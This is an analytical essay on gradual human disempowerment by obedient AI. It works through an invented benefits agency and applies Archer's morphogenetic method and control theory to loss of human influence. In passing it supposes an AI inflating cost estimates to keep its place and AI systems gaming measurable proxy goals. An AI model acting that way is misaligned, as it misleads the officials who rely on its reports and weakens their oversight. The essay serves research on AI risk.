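# Modelling gradual loss of human control as structural change rather than AI misbehaviour

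## How people could lose influence to AI systems that follow instructions

Gradual disempowerment is a slow, possibly irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture, in which AI systems come to do the work of running society without ever seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues named the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), and by October 2026 it had reached general news coverage such as CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. It differs from the better-known fear that AI systems will deceive or overpower their makers. Humanity might stay numerous and prosperous throughout, and people might even keep their public offices and votes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, describes an outcome in which "formal authority could persist while effective influence disappeared". It counts that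 outcome as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining their influence.

### An invented benefits agency

In a hypothetical case, a national agency that pays disability, housing and unemployment support to several million people replaces its officials with AI systems, one office at a time. Its managers start with the office that takes in claims, because the backlog there embarrasses the minister. They replace the assessment staff next, because the AI systems make fewer errors, and then the staff who handle appeals and fraud. The policy unit, whose economists used to tell ministers what a change in the rules would cost, goes last. At every step, somebody with the authority to decide compares the two services and picks the better one. The AI systems carry out every lawful instruction in the spirit in which the minister gave it.

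Some years later, a new minister wants to loosen the test for disability support, as the governing party promised voters. No AI system refuses, and the one in the policy unit accurately sets out what the change involves. The finance ministry has already spent the savings from automation. The tax and housing departments have their own AI systems that use the agency's assessments as inputs and would need rebuilding. The change would also breach a spending law that parliament passed counting on the savings. Nobody on the staff knows the rules well enough to find a cheaper route, or to check whether one exists. The AI systems would shut down if the minister ordered it, but several million people would then go unpaid because the agency no longer has the staff to pay them. So the test stays as it is. Claimants can appeal, but the appeals system decides each case promptly and correctly under the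 existing rules. They might once have found an official who would overlook a missed deadline or warn a newspaper, but those officials have gone.

PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) describes American states that already run unemployment claims through AI. A high volume of submissions gives agencies one reason to automate quickly. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 possible cases, across 11 jurisdictions, of public services facing a surge of submissions that AI tools had made easy to produce. They report that some German social courts largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55 per cent rise in caseload in 2025. They rate complex services with money at stake as the most exposed, a description that fits disability support fairly well. They also expect governments to stop most such surges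 by other means, such as fees, so agencies may be tempted to automate even though they don't have to.

Tight budgets could also lead organisations to reduce human oversight of AI systems. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports a conference talk by Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture, who said of human oversight that "we just don't have the resources anymore". Rojas was describing software agents with minimal privileges on a closely monitored network, which is very different from deciding who gets disability support. A Customs and Border Protection adviser at the same event wanted to keep people in the loop.

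### Alignment, threat models and structure

AI researchers would call the agency's AI systems aligned, which means only that they do what their operator intends. An operator can intend things that harm the public, or intend well and achieve nothing. Kulveit and colleagues extend the term to societal systems such as economies and states, which are aligned to the extent that they reward and produce outcomes people want. Every AI system inside an institution can therefore be aligned while the institution drifts away from what people want. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes a related distinction between control over AI systems and control over the things people care about. The minister in the example still controls the AI systems but has lost control over who gets support.

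A threat model, a term from computer security, is an account of what causes a particular harm, the steps by which it happens, and where somebody could interrupt it. Threat models can explain a harm by agency, meaning what a particular actor did, or by structure, meaning the arrangements and incentives already in place when people act. For example, a driver stuck in traffic on a bridge on Monday morning could explain the jam by agency and blame a van driver who changed lanes without looking. The driver could also explain it by structure and blame the office hours and road layout that put ten thousand cars on the bridge at eight o'clock. Those structural causes would still fill the bridge most Mondays if the van driver were more careful.

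The benefits agency example fits two kinds of model. In an agent-centric model, people lose influence because of the goals and actions of AI systems that misbehave. In a structural model, the loss comes from changes in institutions, incentives and dependence, and can happen even if every AI system behaves perfectly.

### The argument of Kulveit and colleagues

The structural argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* consists of six claims:

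1. People take part in large societal systems, such as governments and economies, which respond to human action and in turn shape everyone's future. At present these systems serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep the systems in line in two ways: explicitly, by acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems rely on human labour and thought.
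3. If the systems come to rely less on human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems depend on one another, so drift in one makes drift in the others worse. A company can turn economic power into favourable regulation, and the regulation into more economic power.
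6. If many systems drift together, people will probably end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", perhaps to the point where they cannot keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

Much of the argument depends on implicit influence, which people have because an institution cannot do its work without them. Explicit influence is easier to see because it works through formal rights such as votes, appeals and ownership, while people can have implicit influence without exercising it on purpose. For example, an official who finds a rule cruel applies it slowly, and a minister who expects this drafts a milder one. Similarly, a government funded by taxes on wages has reason to keep wage earners healthy and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if its revenue came from taxes on AI profits instead, it would have little incentive to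 see that citizens are represented.

The right to strike shows how much explicit influence can depend on implicit influence. Even if a legislature protects that right forever, it gives workers very little influence once their employer no longer needs them. Similarly, the minister's power to give instructions was useful as long as officials in a policy unit could say which instructions would work and argue with one another about it.

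Kulveit and colleagues respond to the common objection that earlier waves of technology also displaced workers and left people better off. They argue that people gained because economies and states needed them, so those gains are no evidence that people would benefit from a technology that removes the need. They add that decision-makers who keep humans in place will lose out to those who do not. This second argument is persuasive for companies in a competitive market, but less so for a benefits agency, which has no rival to put it out of business. A minister could keep the agency's officials and pay for them. Pressure to replace them has to come from elsewhere, such as a finance ministry that compares departments' costs or claimants who are tired of waiting, and ministers have resisted both before.

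People may also resist losing influence, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for leaving such resistance out. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect the interdependence of economy, state and culture to weaken it. They expect voters who use the state to protect human jobs to face companies that use their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion. Their paper relies more on argument than on measurement to support the claim that these pressures will outweigh resistance.

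*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, the version of the paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, concedes that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. It also states that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions "are not sufficient". If those methods are sufficient, the structural model loses most of its practical interest.

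### Earlier structural accounts of AI risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe made a related argument before Kulveit and colleagues. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), they complained that analysts divided AI risks into only two groups. Accident risks come from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Misuse risks come from people who use AI unethically, such as by faking video for political disruption. Both groups focus on the last step in the causal chain, the faulty machine or the culpable user. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to look further back, at how a technology changes the choices that face competent and well-meaning people. They used the example of European railways before the First World War, which worked exactly as their builders intended. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all,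 and on one reading, which historians still debate, this helped to bring on the war and widen it.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish agency from structure by asking whether the risk would have fallen much if one actor had behaved differently. They argue that in many situations it would hardly have changed. They compare these situations to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope may matter more than whatever set the snow moving.

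One event can have causes of several kinds. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Commentators at first blamed its vision software, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had turned off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' and wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), a forum post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, uses such cases to argue that structure is a perspective on any risk rather than a separate class of risks. On this view, it makes little sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, but one can still ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a given risk, compared with other measures. Classifying the benefits agency's case therefore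 does not settle the matter.

A month after Zwetsloot and Dafoe, *What failure looks like*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), described a slow loss of control that resembles the agency much more closely. Christiano observes that machine learning is good at achieving goals people can measure. A police force, for example, can reduce reported crime more easily than actual crime. In this scenario, as AI systems grow more capable, institutions get better at meeting such proxy goals and human reasoning has less influence, but there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. Christiano also describes leaders of automated bureaucracies and armies who discover that their authority is only nominal.

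The resemblance is limited because Christiano's story is about AI systems that do not try to do what their operators want. In a comment under the post, he explained that it describes what happens "if we fail to solve intent alignment". A benefits system that cut recorded errors by scaring off difficult claimants would fit that story, but the agency's AI systems do what the minister intends.

In the same discussion, Carl Shulman objected that people with fairly well-aligned AI will use it to put things right, while people who have lost the power to put things right will soon lose nearly everything, so the middle ground is unstable. On this view, the minister in charge of the agency should ask the AI systems for a way back. The systems could train new officials, redraft the spending law and plan a transition that nobody else would have had time to design. A structural model needs to explain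 why no minister asks, or why asking would not help.

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave a reason why the loss of control would be irreversible: people will have built a collective system much more powerful than themselves, and almost all of the "people" doing anything in the world will not want them to undo it. The quotation marks are Christiano's, and "people" here seems to include AI systems with wants of their own. An obedient AI system has no such wants, so this reason doesn't apply in a strictly structural model. In that model, the opposition has to come from human beings: the finance ministry, the suppliers, and claimants who fear a missed payment more than a harsh rule.

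Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, went furthest in explaining the problem without relying on particular actors. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result regardless of which agents carry out which steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Persuading the whole group not to go may be easier than persuading one member to stay behind.

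Critch then tells several versions of a story in which companies automate themselves into a "production web" that no longer needs people. Management software comes first in one version and coding software in another; in a third, banks automate to keep up, whereas earlier the companies had bypassed them. The ending stays the same because competitive pressure to produce acts as a control loop that corrects for the differences. Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down individual AI systems may not be enough. Misalignment still plays some part in the story, since the companies' real objectives are opaque products of training, and people eventually discover that those objectives conflict with human survival. Kulveit and colleagues discuss both Christiano and Critch as predecessors, and add a version in which the drift can continue while each AI system follows its specification.

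### Two diagnoses of the same agency

In this case, an analyst with an agent-centric model would search the agency for an AI system that did something its operators never intended, and would find none. The analyst might suspect, for example, that the system in the policy unit inflated the cost of reform to keep its place. That suspicion is reasonable, given how often researchers have caught AI systems misbehaving, and if correct it would explain everything the minister saw. The analyst could then blame the supplier who sold the AI systems or the finance minister who spent the savings, but each of them acted lawfully, for reasons that anyone else in the job would have shared.

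An analyst using a structural model would say that the agency stopped needing its officials, which removed both the informal resistance that had protected claimants and the knowledge that had made ministers' instructions effective. Budgets, laws and other departments then came to depend on the new arrangement. A new minister or supplier would inherit the same position.

The invented case establishes only that people could lose influence in this way without AI misbehaviour. It assumes obedience from the start, so it cannot show which analyst would be right about a real agency. The minister cannot tell an honest estimate that rules out reform from a dishonest one, but the two problems need different remedies. If an AI system has been distorting its estimates, auditors can find the fault, engineers can correct it, and the minister's instructions start to work again. If the structural diagnosis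 is right, the auditors certify every AI system as sound and the disability test still does not change. To avoid this, the agency would have needed to keep enough officials to do part of the work by hand, an expense that looks like waste in every year when nothing goes wrong.

Critch regards agent-focused and agent-agnostic explanations as complementary, like chemistry and biology as descriptions of one body, and thinks that both kinds of intervention are arguably necessary. Even if they are, a government with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend on each. That decision depends on whether the structural model explains something that the agent-centric model misses, and whether it changes what anyone should do. Neither question has a clear answer while "structure" means only whatever individuals did not choose. The sociologist Margaret Archer's morphogenetic method gives the structural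 model definite steps by separating the arrangements people inherit, what they then do, and the arrangements that result.

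## The morphogenetic method of explaining social change

Margaret Archer began to develop the morphogenetic method in the 1970s, while trying to explain why England and France had such different school systems. The question arose from a period of research in Paris in 1968, according to *Contributions to realist social theory* (Archer and Morgan, 2020), an interview from late in Archer's career. Basil Bernstein in England and Pierre Bourdieu in France were the leading figures in the sociology of education, but both wrote as if the school system around them made no difference to their theories. Archer wanted to know where each system had come from, who had wanted it, and why it lasted.

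The answer was to divide the history of an institution into stages. Morphogenesis, biologists' term for the development of an organism's shape, here means a change in the form of a social arrangement, and morphostasis means that the form stays the same.

### The cycle and its dates

Archer divides history into cycles and marks four points in each, from T1 to T4. At T1 people find arrangements already in place, such as laws, budgets, job descriptions and the ownership of buildings. They chose few of these arrangements, but their places in them make some actions easier than others, which Archer calls structural conditioning. From T2 to T3, the stage of social interaction, individuals and organised groups pursue what they want under those conditions, with or against one another. By T4 they have either changed the arrangements (structural elaboration) or left them much as they were (morphostasis).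 The arrangements in place at T4 are the starting conditions, or T1, of the next cycle.

In the invented benefits agency, T1 might be the year before automation, when the agency had a backlog, an embarrassed minister and a large staff who knew the rules. T2 to T3 would be the years when managers automated one office after another, while suppliers, claimants and the finance ministry pressed for what they wanted. At T4, nobody at the agency knows the rules well, and parliament has passed a spending law that counts on the savings. The new minister who wants to loosen the disability test starts from these conditions, which are T1 of a second cycle.

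In real history, these phases overlap. Old arrangements keep influencing people while new ones take shape, so conditioning never stops, and T4 is rarely a single day. The investigator has to decide where a cycle ends and give a reason. Archer ended a cycle with the creation of a state school system because conflicts over education followed a different course once the system existed.

Researchers usually work through the cycle backwards. They notice something odd at T4, ask who did what between T2 and T3, and then return to T1 to find out why those people cared. Archer and Morgan add that what people wanted to avoid often matters more than what they wanted.

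The groups themselves may also change during a cycle, which Archer calls double morphogenesis. A successful campaign can turn scattered complainers into a permanent association and break up the group it defeated. At the benefits agency, the officials who once resisted harsh rules have found other jobs by T4. Even if each of them still disapproves, they are no longer a group a minister has to deal with.

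Archer traces ideas through a parallel cycle, because beliefs and material arrangements can change at different speeds. For example, an agency could automate its appeals office years before the public stops believing that a human reads every appeal. Beliefs and arrangements that support each other tend to last, while a mismatch between them gives people more to fight about.

### Why structure and action need separate dates

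Archer calls the separation of structure and action analytical dualism. The separation is only analytical because an institution exists only as long as people keep it going. An investigator can still separate the two in time, since a structure exists before the actions that change it and the changed structure exists after them. *Morphogenetic Theory and the Constructivist Institutionalist Challenge* (Newman, 2019) gives the example of a politician whose only aim is to reform the political system, but who has to work within the existing system and whose reforms produce results later, if at all. Structures and people also have different properties, in that a school system can be centralised in a way a person cannot, and only people can reflect on their situation.

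Archer thinks social theorists keep merging individuals with social structure, a mistake she calls conflation. Theorists who explain everything from individuals would say the benefits agency automated because its managers liked automation, but would struggle to explain why managers with quite different tastes might have done the same. Those who explain everything from structure would say the budget made automation inevitable, but would struggle to explain why another agency with the same budget kept its officials.

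Archer's main opponent was the British sociologist Anthony Giddens, who tried to avoid both mistakes by fusing structure and action. For Giddens, structure consists of rules and resources that exist only as people remember and use them, much as a language exists only in what its speakers know and say. Archer objects that neither structure nor action then ever comes first, so we cannot ask how they affect each other over time. Robert Archer, a different author, argues this at length in a chapter of *Realist Perspectives on Management and Organisations* (Ackroyd and Fleetwood, eds., 2000). He quotes Giddens's reply to Margaret Archer that structure and action both belong to "a single 'realm'", human activity. Robert Archer answers that Giddens elsewhere describes constraints as a given part of the social environment that people face. Constraints can be given only if they already existed, and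 organisations do outlast the people who worked in them.

The disagreement may be smaller than either side thought. Knio (2018) notes in *The morphogenetic approach and immanent causality* that the sociologist Rob Stones considers Giddens's view entirely compatible with Archer's. Giddens's view allows a historian to put events in order, but Archer's method requires it. In the case of the benefits agency, the order is what needs explaining, because the new minister had no part in the decisions that now block reform.

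### Interests, costs and organised groups

Inherited arrangements affect what people do mainly by giving them interests. A vested interest, in Archer's sense, comes with a position, so whoever holds the position acquires the interest. An official in the assessment office has an interest in keeping assessment manual, and may lose that interest after moving to the team that buys software.

People can act against a vested interest, but they usually lose something by doing so. In Robert Archer's example, nobody can force a student to attend lectures or complete coursework and examinations, but the university may expel a student who doesn't. Margaret Archer uses the economic idea of opportunity cost, which is what a person gives up by choosing one course over another, to explain how a structure can influence people without controlling them. Newman points out that people often lose the position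 itself. A manager who refuses to automate may save the officials' jobs but lose his or her own. Newman also notes that people have their own ideas of what is good for them, which may have little to do with their positions, so an analyst cannot deduce what somebody will do from their job alone.

Archer uses the term primary agents for people who share a position, perhaps without knowing it, and have neither stated their common interests nor organised to pursue them. Most benefit claimants are primary agents. They can still change an institution by accident, as when thousands of them separately find it easier to apply online and the agency closes its counters. Corporate agents are groups that have organised and know what they want, such as a trade union, a disability charity or an association of software suppliers. Archer expects corporate agents to direct most deliberate change, but they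 have to deal with pressures that primary agents create. *Morphogenesis and realist meta-theory* (2014) identifies the "conflicting pressures of primary and corporate agency" as one of Archer's mechanisms of change. Archer had human groups in mind, and whether an AI system could count as either kind of agent is a separate question.

A group's best strategy depends partly on how the institutions around it relate to each other. In *Realist Social Theory* (1995), Archer classifies these relations by whether two institutions need each other and whether each helps or obstructs the other's work. Each of the four combinations encourages a different strategy, which Archer calls a situational logic.

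| How the institutions relate | Strategy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| They need each other and work well together | Protection | A civil service college trains officials for the benefits agency, which has no other source of recruits. Both resist changes to the training. |
| They need each other but get in each other's way | Compromise | The agency needs money from the finance ministry, which wants to spend less but needs somebody to pay benefits lawfully. They bargain every year. |
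| They do not need each other and get in each other's way | Elimination | Two software companies offer the agency incompatible systems. Each tries to have the other's contract cancelled. |
| They do not need each other but work well together | Opportunism | A company that built software to read insurance claims discovers that it can also read benefit claims, and offers it to the agency. |

Protection tends to preserve arrangements because everyone involved has something to lose. Opportunism tends to bring rapid change because people can try a new combination without first giving up an old one. In Archer's later work, which *Morphogenesis and realist meta-theory* quotes, the spread of such combinations, called "contingent compatibilities", is a possible source of change across whole societies. For example, university computer scientists wanted people to use their inventions and companies wanted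 to make money from them, so the two groups had good reason to work together.

Archer also distinguishes conflict between people from a poor fit between institutions, following a 1964 argument by the sociologist David Lockwood. Archer and Morgan argue that anger does not necessarily change a system, and that transformation is more likely when the institutions also work badly together. Claimants might therefore be furious with the agency for ten years without changing it, as long as the agency, the finance ministry and the courts still work well together.

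### How England and France got their school systems

Archer applied the method in *Social Origins of Educational Systems* (1979). According to *Sociology and history* (2009), its thesis is that modern school systems are either centralised or decentralised, and that the political and social conflicts of their early years condition how they work afterwards. Archer divides this history into two cycles, the first ending with the creation of a state system and the second running from then to 1975.

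At the start of the earlier cycle, churches dominated education because they owned the schools and supplied the teachers. Other groups that wanted to change what schools taught had to contend with them. In France, opponents of the Catholic Church took control of the state during the Revolution and used it to confiscate church property. This removed the old schools faster than anybody could replace them. Napoleon filled the gap with the Imperial University, a single body that controlled teaching throughout the country.

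In England, the opponents of the established Church had no such control over the state, so they founded schools of their own. The Church answered by founding more. Neither side could drive the other out, and both turned to Parliament for money and favourable laws. Between 1870 and 1902, Parliament assembled a state system from these networks, which kept much of their independence.

Both countries ended the cycle with the same components, including schools, universities, teachers and texts, but arranged them differently, and the next cycle started from that arrangement. English teachers could begin changes in their own schools, and outside groups could deal with schools directly, while in France most changes had to go through national politics. A French teacher in 1965 had to wait for Paris to approve a change that an English teacher could just try, though neither had taken part in the conflicts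 that produced this difference. English education therefore changed in small steps, while in France long delays alternated with bursts of legislation and occasional direct action. In 1968 Archer watched the French government promise universities more autonomy to calm the protests and then take much of it back.

The churches lost their control of education but kept trying to influence it, or "stayed in the educational game", as Archer and Morgan put it. An investigator who looked only at the winners would miss why the English system made so much room for the churches.

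This explanation is plausible, but it rests on few cases. Archer's book also covers Denmark and Russia, which makes four countries, all European. France might also have centralised its schools without the conflict over them. Alexis de Tocqueville argued in the nineteenth century that the French monarchy had centralised the country's administration well before the Revolution. Archer's dates weaken this objection somewhat, because the monarchy had left most teaching to the Church, so central control of schools came later than central control of much else. But the revolutionaries' habits of government may still have mattered more than the conflict over schools.

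### Objections to the method

Archer belonged to the critical realists, who hold that social structures are real causes even though nobody can observe them directly. Archer calls structures emergent, meaning they have properties their parts lack, as water has properties that hydrogen and oxygen lack. *Ontogenesis versus Morphogenesis* objects that Archer uses the idea in two incompatible ways. In some passages, structures and people are distinct things that act on each other at different times. In others, people are the parts that make up structures, and it is hard to see how a structure could exist before its own parts. Archer also grants that only people make things happen, which seems to leave structures with no causal role. The sociologist Anthony King had argued earlier that social structure is simply everything that people have done, past and present.

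Archer replies that a structure needs people, but not necessarily the current ones. In Newman's account, it comes before any particular group of occupants, but not before people in general. For example, legislators passed the spending law that restricts the new minister, and many of them have since retired. Archer also rejects the argument that structures have no causal influence because people have to carry out their effects. She compares it to concluding that a power station is irrelevant because the wires in a house carry the electricity to the lights.

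King could accept most of this reply, since his definition already includes what people did in the past. Much of the dispute is about what to call the results of past action, and an analyst of the benefits agency can leave it unsettled as long as both sides agree that earlier decisions limit later ones. *Ontogenesis versus Morphogenesis* raises a harder problem for the structural model by arguing that structures depend on what people are collectively doing now. Parliament could repeal the spending law in an afternoon, so an analyst who says that the law blocks reform has to explain why members of parliament do not vote to repeal it, and who would punish them if they did.

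Dépelteau (2016), in *Relational Thinking*, rejects the division between structure and agency. His relational sociology starts with the relations between people, and on this view Archer treats a single fluid process as two fixed things. Archer, conversely, objected that theorists of "liquid" society use imagery of flows that leaves no room for groups pursuing their interests. Dépelteau's warning still matters when an analyst describes something like "the finance ministry", which consists of people who may disagree and change their minds.

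Of Archer's critics, Newman takes the political scientist Colin Hay most seriously. In 2002 Hay argued that Archer begins by separating structure and agency for convenience and ends by treating them as separate things that exist in different periods. Newman answers that both are present throughout the cycle, and that at each stage the analyst asks only which is affecting the other. Hay later objected, partly in work with Andreas Gofas, that nobody's position gives them an interest, because people first have to interpret their situation and decide what they value. For example, faced with a backlog of claims, one minister might buy AI systems while another might hire more staff.

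Newman agrees that people always interpret their situations but insists that they are interpreting something, and that their actions have consequences whether or not they foresee them. The benefits agency example supports Newman, because the agency could lose the ability to check its own calculations without anybody noticing and would still be just as dependent on its AI systems. Hay is right, however, that an analyst cannot infer a minister's decision from a budget. Newman also concedes that Archer's scheme has no clear place for the physical world, and that part of its account of how ideas combine with material interests covers only organised groups, although unorganised people have ideas too.

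*Integrating Christopher Alexander's design theory into Margaret Archer's morphogenetic approach*, by Mark Carrigan, who helped edit a collection of Archer's papers, reports Nicos Mouzelis's criticism that Archer consistently puts time before space and so neglects how people exercise power across space. Carrigan calls this the best critique he has read. He wonders whether the architectural theory of Christopher Alexander, who studied how built forms develop, could fill the gap, though he suspects that Alexander also overlooked power. An analyst could make a simpler repair by recording, at each of Archer's four dates, where the important resources are and who can give orders to whom, which her method does not prompt an analyst to ask. If a supplier runs the agency's AI systems from another country, for example, the minister may be unable to replace them even with the money and the votes to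 do so.

Archer also admitted, in a passage Carrigan quotes in *the purpose of the morphogenetic approach and the role of social ontology*, that the morphogenetic approach "explains nothing" until a researcher fills it in. Archer meant this as a description of a toolkit, but it invites the objection that nobody could ever test the method, because the analyst can call any change in an institution morphogenesis and any lack of change morphostasis.

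This is true of the framework by itself, but an account that applies it to a particular case makes claims that can be false. Archer's explanation of English schools would fail if the rival networks had appeared only after the state system. The spending law could not explain the minister's failure if parliament passed it after the minister had given up. Checking dates is a weak test, though, because a historian who knows the outcome can find a vested interest behind almost anything. A better test would be to write down each group's position and likely losses at T1, and predict what the group will do before looking at what it did.

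### Archer's framework applied to AI

Bircan and Özbilgin (2024), in *Unmasking Inequalities of the Code*, use Archer's method to study how AI affects inequality. Their cases come from five countries, and two concern welfare systems. In the Netherlands, a system for detecting benefit fraud led to false accusations against thousands of families, with low-income and immigrant families hit hardest. In Australia, the "robodebt" scheme sent welfare recipients demands for money they did not owe. Bircan and Özbilgin classify the Dutch case as morphostasis because the technology reproduced existing inequalities. They find both change and continuity in app-based delivery work, which created a new kind of job but preserved the workers' weak position.

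They also use Archer's terms to sort their remedies. They associate giving AI systems legal status, so that people could hold them accountable, with morphostasis, and shared ownership of AI companies with morphogenesis. Their other proposals are global governance and regular audits of algorithms. All four address some people being treated worse than others, whereas gradual disempowerment could affect nearly everybody.

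Bircan and Özbilgin label their cases but do not date the stages from T1 to T4. They come closest to dating them in the case of British school-leavers' grades in 2020, when the pandemic had forced exams to be cancelled. The regulator used an algorithm to keep the spread of grades similar to that of earlier years, and it disproportionately harmed students from poorer backgrounds. The government abandoned the algorithm after a public outcry. Bircan and Özbilgin match the inherited norms behind the algorithm to conditioning, the outcry to interaction and the withdrawal to elaboration. But they also label the withdrawal morphostasis, even though they describe it as a shift in structural conditions, which in Archer's terms would be morphogenesis.

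Choosing a date for T4 would help to settle which label fits. If T4 is 17 August 2020, when the government dropped the algorithm, the way of awarding grades had changed. By 2023, students in England had been sitting examinations again for two summers and grades were close to their pre-pandemic pattern, so an analyst who placed T4 then would find that the old arrangement had largely survived. An analyst studying the benefits agency faces the same choice, and setting T4 too early could mean mistaking a temporary loss of influence for a permanent one.

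No published work appears to apply Archer's full cycle to gradual loss of human control, so its application to the benefits agency here is new. To compare T1 with T4, the analyst needs to define human influence so that it can be measured at both dates.

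## Defining what is lost and how to measure it

Most writing on AI safety uses "loss of control" to mean losing control of an AI system, but the minister never lost control of one. To compare T1 with T4, a modeller needs a definition that also covers losing control of the things people care about, such as who gets disability support.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set "plausibly attainable goals" that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, which will happen anyway, or a lottery win, which nobody can achieve reliably without cheating. The condition about foregone conclusions matters for the agency because a minister who likes the current disability test will get the policy they want even if they do nothing. To find out whether ministers control the test, an analyst has to look at a minister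 who wants to change it.

The definition separates the entity that sets a goal, which may be a person or a group, from the system it uses to achieve the goal. We write f(g, s) = yes if system s can reliably achieve goal g, and an entity controls g if it has at least one such system available. The minister controls the goal of paying existing claimants on time because the agency can reliably achieve it, but the same agency cannot reliably achieve the minister's goal of loosening the test. In the structural model, human influence is this kind of control applied to institutions, meaning people's ability to set goals for their institutions and reliably have them achieved.

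### Four requirements for control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* lists four requirements for control, most of which come from cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. One is that people can set plausible goals and change them when circumstances change. The minister can announce a looser test, but the officials who knew which versions of the reform could succeed have left, so the agency only appears to meet this requirement.

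A system also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, determines whether it is too cold, and turns on the heating. The agency's loop for payments works better than it did before automation, but its loop for reform is harder to judge. According to a theorem by the cyberneticians Conant and Ashby, a good decision-maker needs a good model of what it regulates, and at the agency only the AI systems have one. If they count as part of the minister's equipment, the minister can get an accurate estimate but cannot act on it, so the loop fails only at the last step. If they do not count, the minister cannot even tell what is wrong.

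The agency most clearly lacks requisite variety, Ashby's term for enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. A heater too weak to warm a room during a blizzard lacks it, and so does a strong enough heater that somebody has set never to run at full power. The agency is like the second heater. Its AI systems could probably administer any disability test anyone could write, but the spending law, the finance ministry's budget and the other departments' software rule out nearly all of those tests.

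Finally, the goals of a system's parts must fit the goals of the whole and not conflict with each other. The agency's AI systems meet this requirement, but the finance ministry wants to keep savings that the reform would use up. That conflict is between people, and ministers had such conflicts long before automation. The four requirements therefore show where the minister has lost control, but not how much of that loss automation caused.

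### Whose influence, and compared with what

A modeller also has to specify whose influence the model describes, what that influence is over, at which level, and against what baseline. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* treats control as depending on who has it and at what level, from long-term strategy to routine operations. The same automation can therefore raise one person's influence while lowering another's.

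| Whose influence | Over what | Change since automation |
|---|---|---|
| The minister | The disability test | Lower, because nobody can find an affordable way to change it |
| The finance minister | Total spending on benefits | Higher, because the spending law protects the savings |
| A claimant with a simple claim | Getting the right payment on time | Higher, because the agency makes fewer errors and has no backlog |
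| A claimant who missed a deadline | Getting an exception | Lower, because the officials who might have overlooked it have gone |
| The supplier's owners | The terms of the next contract | Higher, because the agency has no staff to do the work instead |

Most claimants have simple claims, so most gain influence over whether they get paid, but as voters they lose influence over the rules. Averaging the two effects would hide the loss, so the model should treat influence over payment and influence over the rules separately.

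Most people could lose influence while a few gain it. The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI systems did all the work, the income would go to the owners of capital, who would still be human, and the people in charge of leading states and AI companies would keep their power. It estimates that well-aligned AI disempowering all humans is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. If power did become that concentrated, a modeller who measured total human influence would find almost no loss, even though the typical person would have lost nearly all of theirs.

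*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. In domination, AI systems have illegitimate power to make people do things they would not otherwise do. In incapacitation, AI systems undermine people's capacity to build a good life, for example by making food, shelter or friendship harder to get. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales defined these terms for AI systems that seize power, so applying them to obedient systems extends the definitions. Bales also mentions that widespread use of AI could disempower people by making the world too complex for them to understand and shape, but sets this possibility aside.

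Disenfranchisement most closely matches the minister's problem, though on a much larger scale. The standard is demanding, because humanity is not disenfranchised if a single human dictator still makes the important decisions, so a modeller who cares about democracy needs to measure citizens' influence separately. Domination fits the agency badly, since no AI system there makes anybody do anything. Incapacitation varies among claimants, because reliable payments make life easier for most, while the strict test leaves others without money for rent.

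Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or even get richer, but AI systems control a growing share of economic decisions and resources. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy, perhaps because AI systems have outbid them for land and energy. A model that tracked only living standards would not capture relative disempowerment.

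Relative decline is not necessarily bad, however. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, pointed out that the aristocracy lost influence through the industrial revolution and that few people now regret it. The comparison is imperfect because other people gained the influence that aristocrats lost, but it shows that a modeller should measure the loss of influence first and argue separately about whether it is harmful.

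The baseline can change the result as much as the choice of people. Ministers also lost arguments with the finance ministry before automation, and the backlog limited what they could promise. Comparing the agency at T4 with the agency at T1 would count the effects of everything else that happened in between, such as a recession, as effects of automation. A fairer baseline would be an agency that faced the same backlog and budget pressure but kept its officials. Nobody can observe that agency, though one in another country might come close.

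### When handing over decisions increases control

Handing decisions to AI might also give people more influence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that aligned AI could do much better on all three counts. It adds that delegation "could increase our effective control of the situation" and that refusing to delegate could be a grave mistake.

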